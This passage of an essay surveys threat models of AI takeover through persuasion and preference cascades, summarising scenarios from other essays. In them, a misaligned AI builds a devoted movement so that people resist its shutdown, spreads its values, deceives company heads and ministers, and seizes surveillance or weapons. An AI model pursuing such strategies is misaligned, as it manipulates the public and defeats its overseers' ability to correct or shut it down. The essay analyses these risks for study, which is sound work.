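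A reader of the essay asked what an AI could do with power if it still needed humans to run the economy. Another reader replied that the AI would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace people, and only then take over. On this view, a cascade would give the AI time and permission, and the AI would gain lasting control by other means.

### Building a movement around an AI

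*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another online essay, describes how an AI might win that permission. In its scenario, a system with harmful goals can influence people on a large scale but can't safely seize weapons or factories. The system runs in a few large data centres, so people could still shut it down. It therefore builds a movement whose members would object if anyone tried.

The movement would offer different messages to different people. Some followers would treat the AI almost as a god. More sceptical ones would see the religious language as a metaphor for a successful partnership between people and machines. The movement would tell the most calculating that they can't win, so they should join and help it.

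That last message could work even on people who dislike the AI, because it changes what they expect others to do without changing their private preferences. It is the closest the essay comes to describing a preference cascade. The other messages rely on slower persuasion, and according to the essay, a real takeover of this kind would not look like sudden mass conversion.

The author calls the scenario very uncertain and gives current conditions admittedly subjective scores, where ten is most favourable to the AI. They give an eight for how unthinkable it would be to shut AI down, because so many people and businesses depend on it, but only a two for how much a movement around any particular AI protects it from shutdown. The scenario also requires one AI to be far ahead of the rest, which scores two as well, since competing developers could build systems that took a faster route to power or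 exposed the first one.

People may depend on AI in general without defending any particular system. An employee who can't imagine working without a chatbot could switch to another company's chatbot the next day. The movement would protect one AI only if its followers thought no other AI could replace it.

An AI with unusual values might also promote them openly and settle for partial success. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that this could work better for the AI than hiding its aims and trying to gain total control later. If influence over 1 percent of the world were worth about 1 percent of the future, it would be worth as much as a 1 percent chance of controlling everything, with much less risk of being shut down. An AI that talks to huge numbers of people every day could mention its values, take them for granted or imply that admired people share them.

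This strategy would be easier to notice than a hidden plot, and the change would probably come gradually. The essay accepts that gradual changes in values might do little harm. They would be much more worrying if the AI's values left no room for anyone else's.

### Turning a few insiders

An AI that won over a few powerful people would not need hidden public support or a tipping point to take power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets. They are likely to think well of the systems they build, and control of a leading company would give an AI access to that company's software, computers and users.

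Persuasion may work differently here than it did in the experiments' 14-minute conversations. A minister might spend years with an AI adviser that was nearly always right, summarised her documents and chose which messages she saw. If it then falsely told her that a colleague was betraying her, she would have good reason to believe it, and much of the evidence she used to check the claim might have come through the adviser too.

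Human advisers also have biases and hidden loyalties. Governments have survived them partly because advisers disagree with one another and no single adviser reaches every minister. An AI that advised the whole cabinet would weaken that protection. Ministers could restore some of it by using systems from different companies, provided those systems did not share the same faults or cooperate with one another.

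Insiders also need other people's support. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that an AI trying to win over its own developers could split the company unless it convinced all the important people at about the same time, and that legislators or foreign governments might still shut it down. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but had to reverse the decision after most of the staff threatened to leave. Employees could make the same threat against an executive who took orders from an AI, as long as the company still needed them.

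### Do people adapt?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* opens with the opposing view of a friend its author debated. The friend thinks there is mostly an efficient market for power: many capable people are already looking for ways to gain it, so easy opportunities don't last. He also thinks that a society, unlike software, notices strange events and pushes back, and that a method that worked once would put everyone on guard against the next attempt.

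The persuasion experiments give this view some support, since most of the effect disappeared within months and each person has limited attention. They are less encouraging about whether people can defend themselves. Participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false. Coaching debaters against the AI did not significantly improve their results. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

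These experiments tested individuals in single conversations, but societies also adapt through laws, newspapers and competition. If both sides in a dispute have persuasive AI, much of its influence may cancel out. The companies that supply the AI would then gain influence instead, because they could decide which positions it argues for.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that societies will adapt in time, because they expect AI to produce and spread ideas faster than people can learn which ones are harmful. They also argue that humans could lose control without any AI seeking power. Governments have had to pay attention to citizens because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to do so, even if elections continue. This already happens to a lesser degree in states funded by oil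 revenue, which depend less on taxing their people.

Suppose that, in Kuran's weighted measure of support, the cooperation of ordinary citizens accounts for 60 percent of the power a government depends on. If they all withdraw it, the government loses its majority. But if machines reduce the citizens' share to 30 percent, the government keeps 70 percent even when every citizen revolts. This shift can happen without anyone changing their opinion and without any single day looking like a takeover.

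### AI in the hands of existing rulers

Governments can use AI to prevent cascades as well as to start them abroad. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

Judging by threshold models, such surveillance could be effective without watching everyone equally well. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, police who identified and removed the one person with a threshold of 1 would stop the riot at a single rioter. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it could exert any pressure, so that protest and revolution would no longer restrain rulers.

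Surveillance can stop people from acting on their discontent without reducing it. If the surveillance failed, or the officials who ran it stopped cooperating, the government might face a larger cascade than it would have earlier. A ruler who could read private opinion accurately might instead make concessions in time, which would leave less discontent for an AI or anyone else to exploit.

### Cascades against AI

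A preference cascade could also turn people against AI. Someone may privately distrust an AI system but keep using it because her colleagues do and her employer rewards enthusiasm. If many people are in her position, a serious accident or a respected colleague's refusal to use the system could show them how many others share their doubts. Evidence that an AI had been secretly trying to influence them could do the same.

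An AI that had gained followers by convincing them that resistance was hopeless would be especially vulnerable to a sudden loss of support. Like Iran's new rulers after 1979, it could not easily tell sincere supporters from people who had joined because it seemed likely to win. The insincere ones would have reason to leave as soon as they expected others to. The AI could guard against this by gaining control of surveillance or weapons while it still had support.

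The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, raises the question of whether people who speak publicly about the pace of AI development are revealing old views or expressing new ones. The signatures can't answer this because they record only public preferences. Anonymous answers from the same people before the letter would be much better evidence. If the signers had held these views for years, others in similar positions are probably still hiding theirs, and each new signature could lead more of them to speak up. If recent events changed the signers' minds, the number of signatures is a better guide to current opinion, and further growth would depend more on what AI systems do next.
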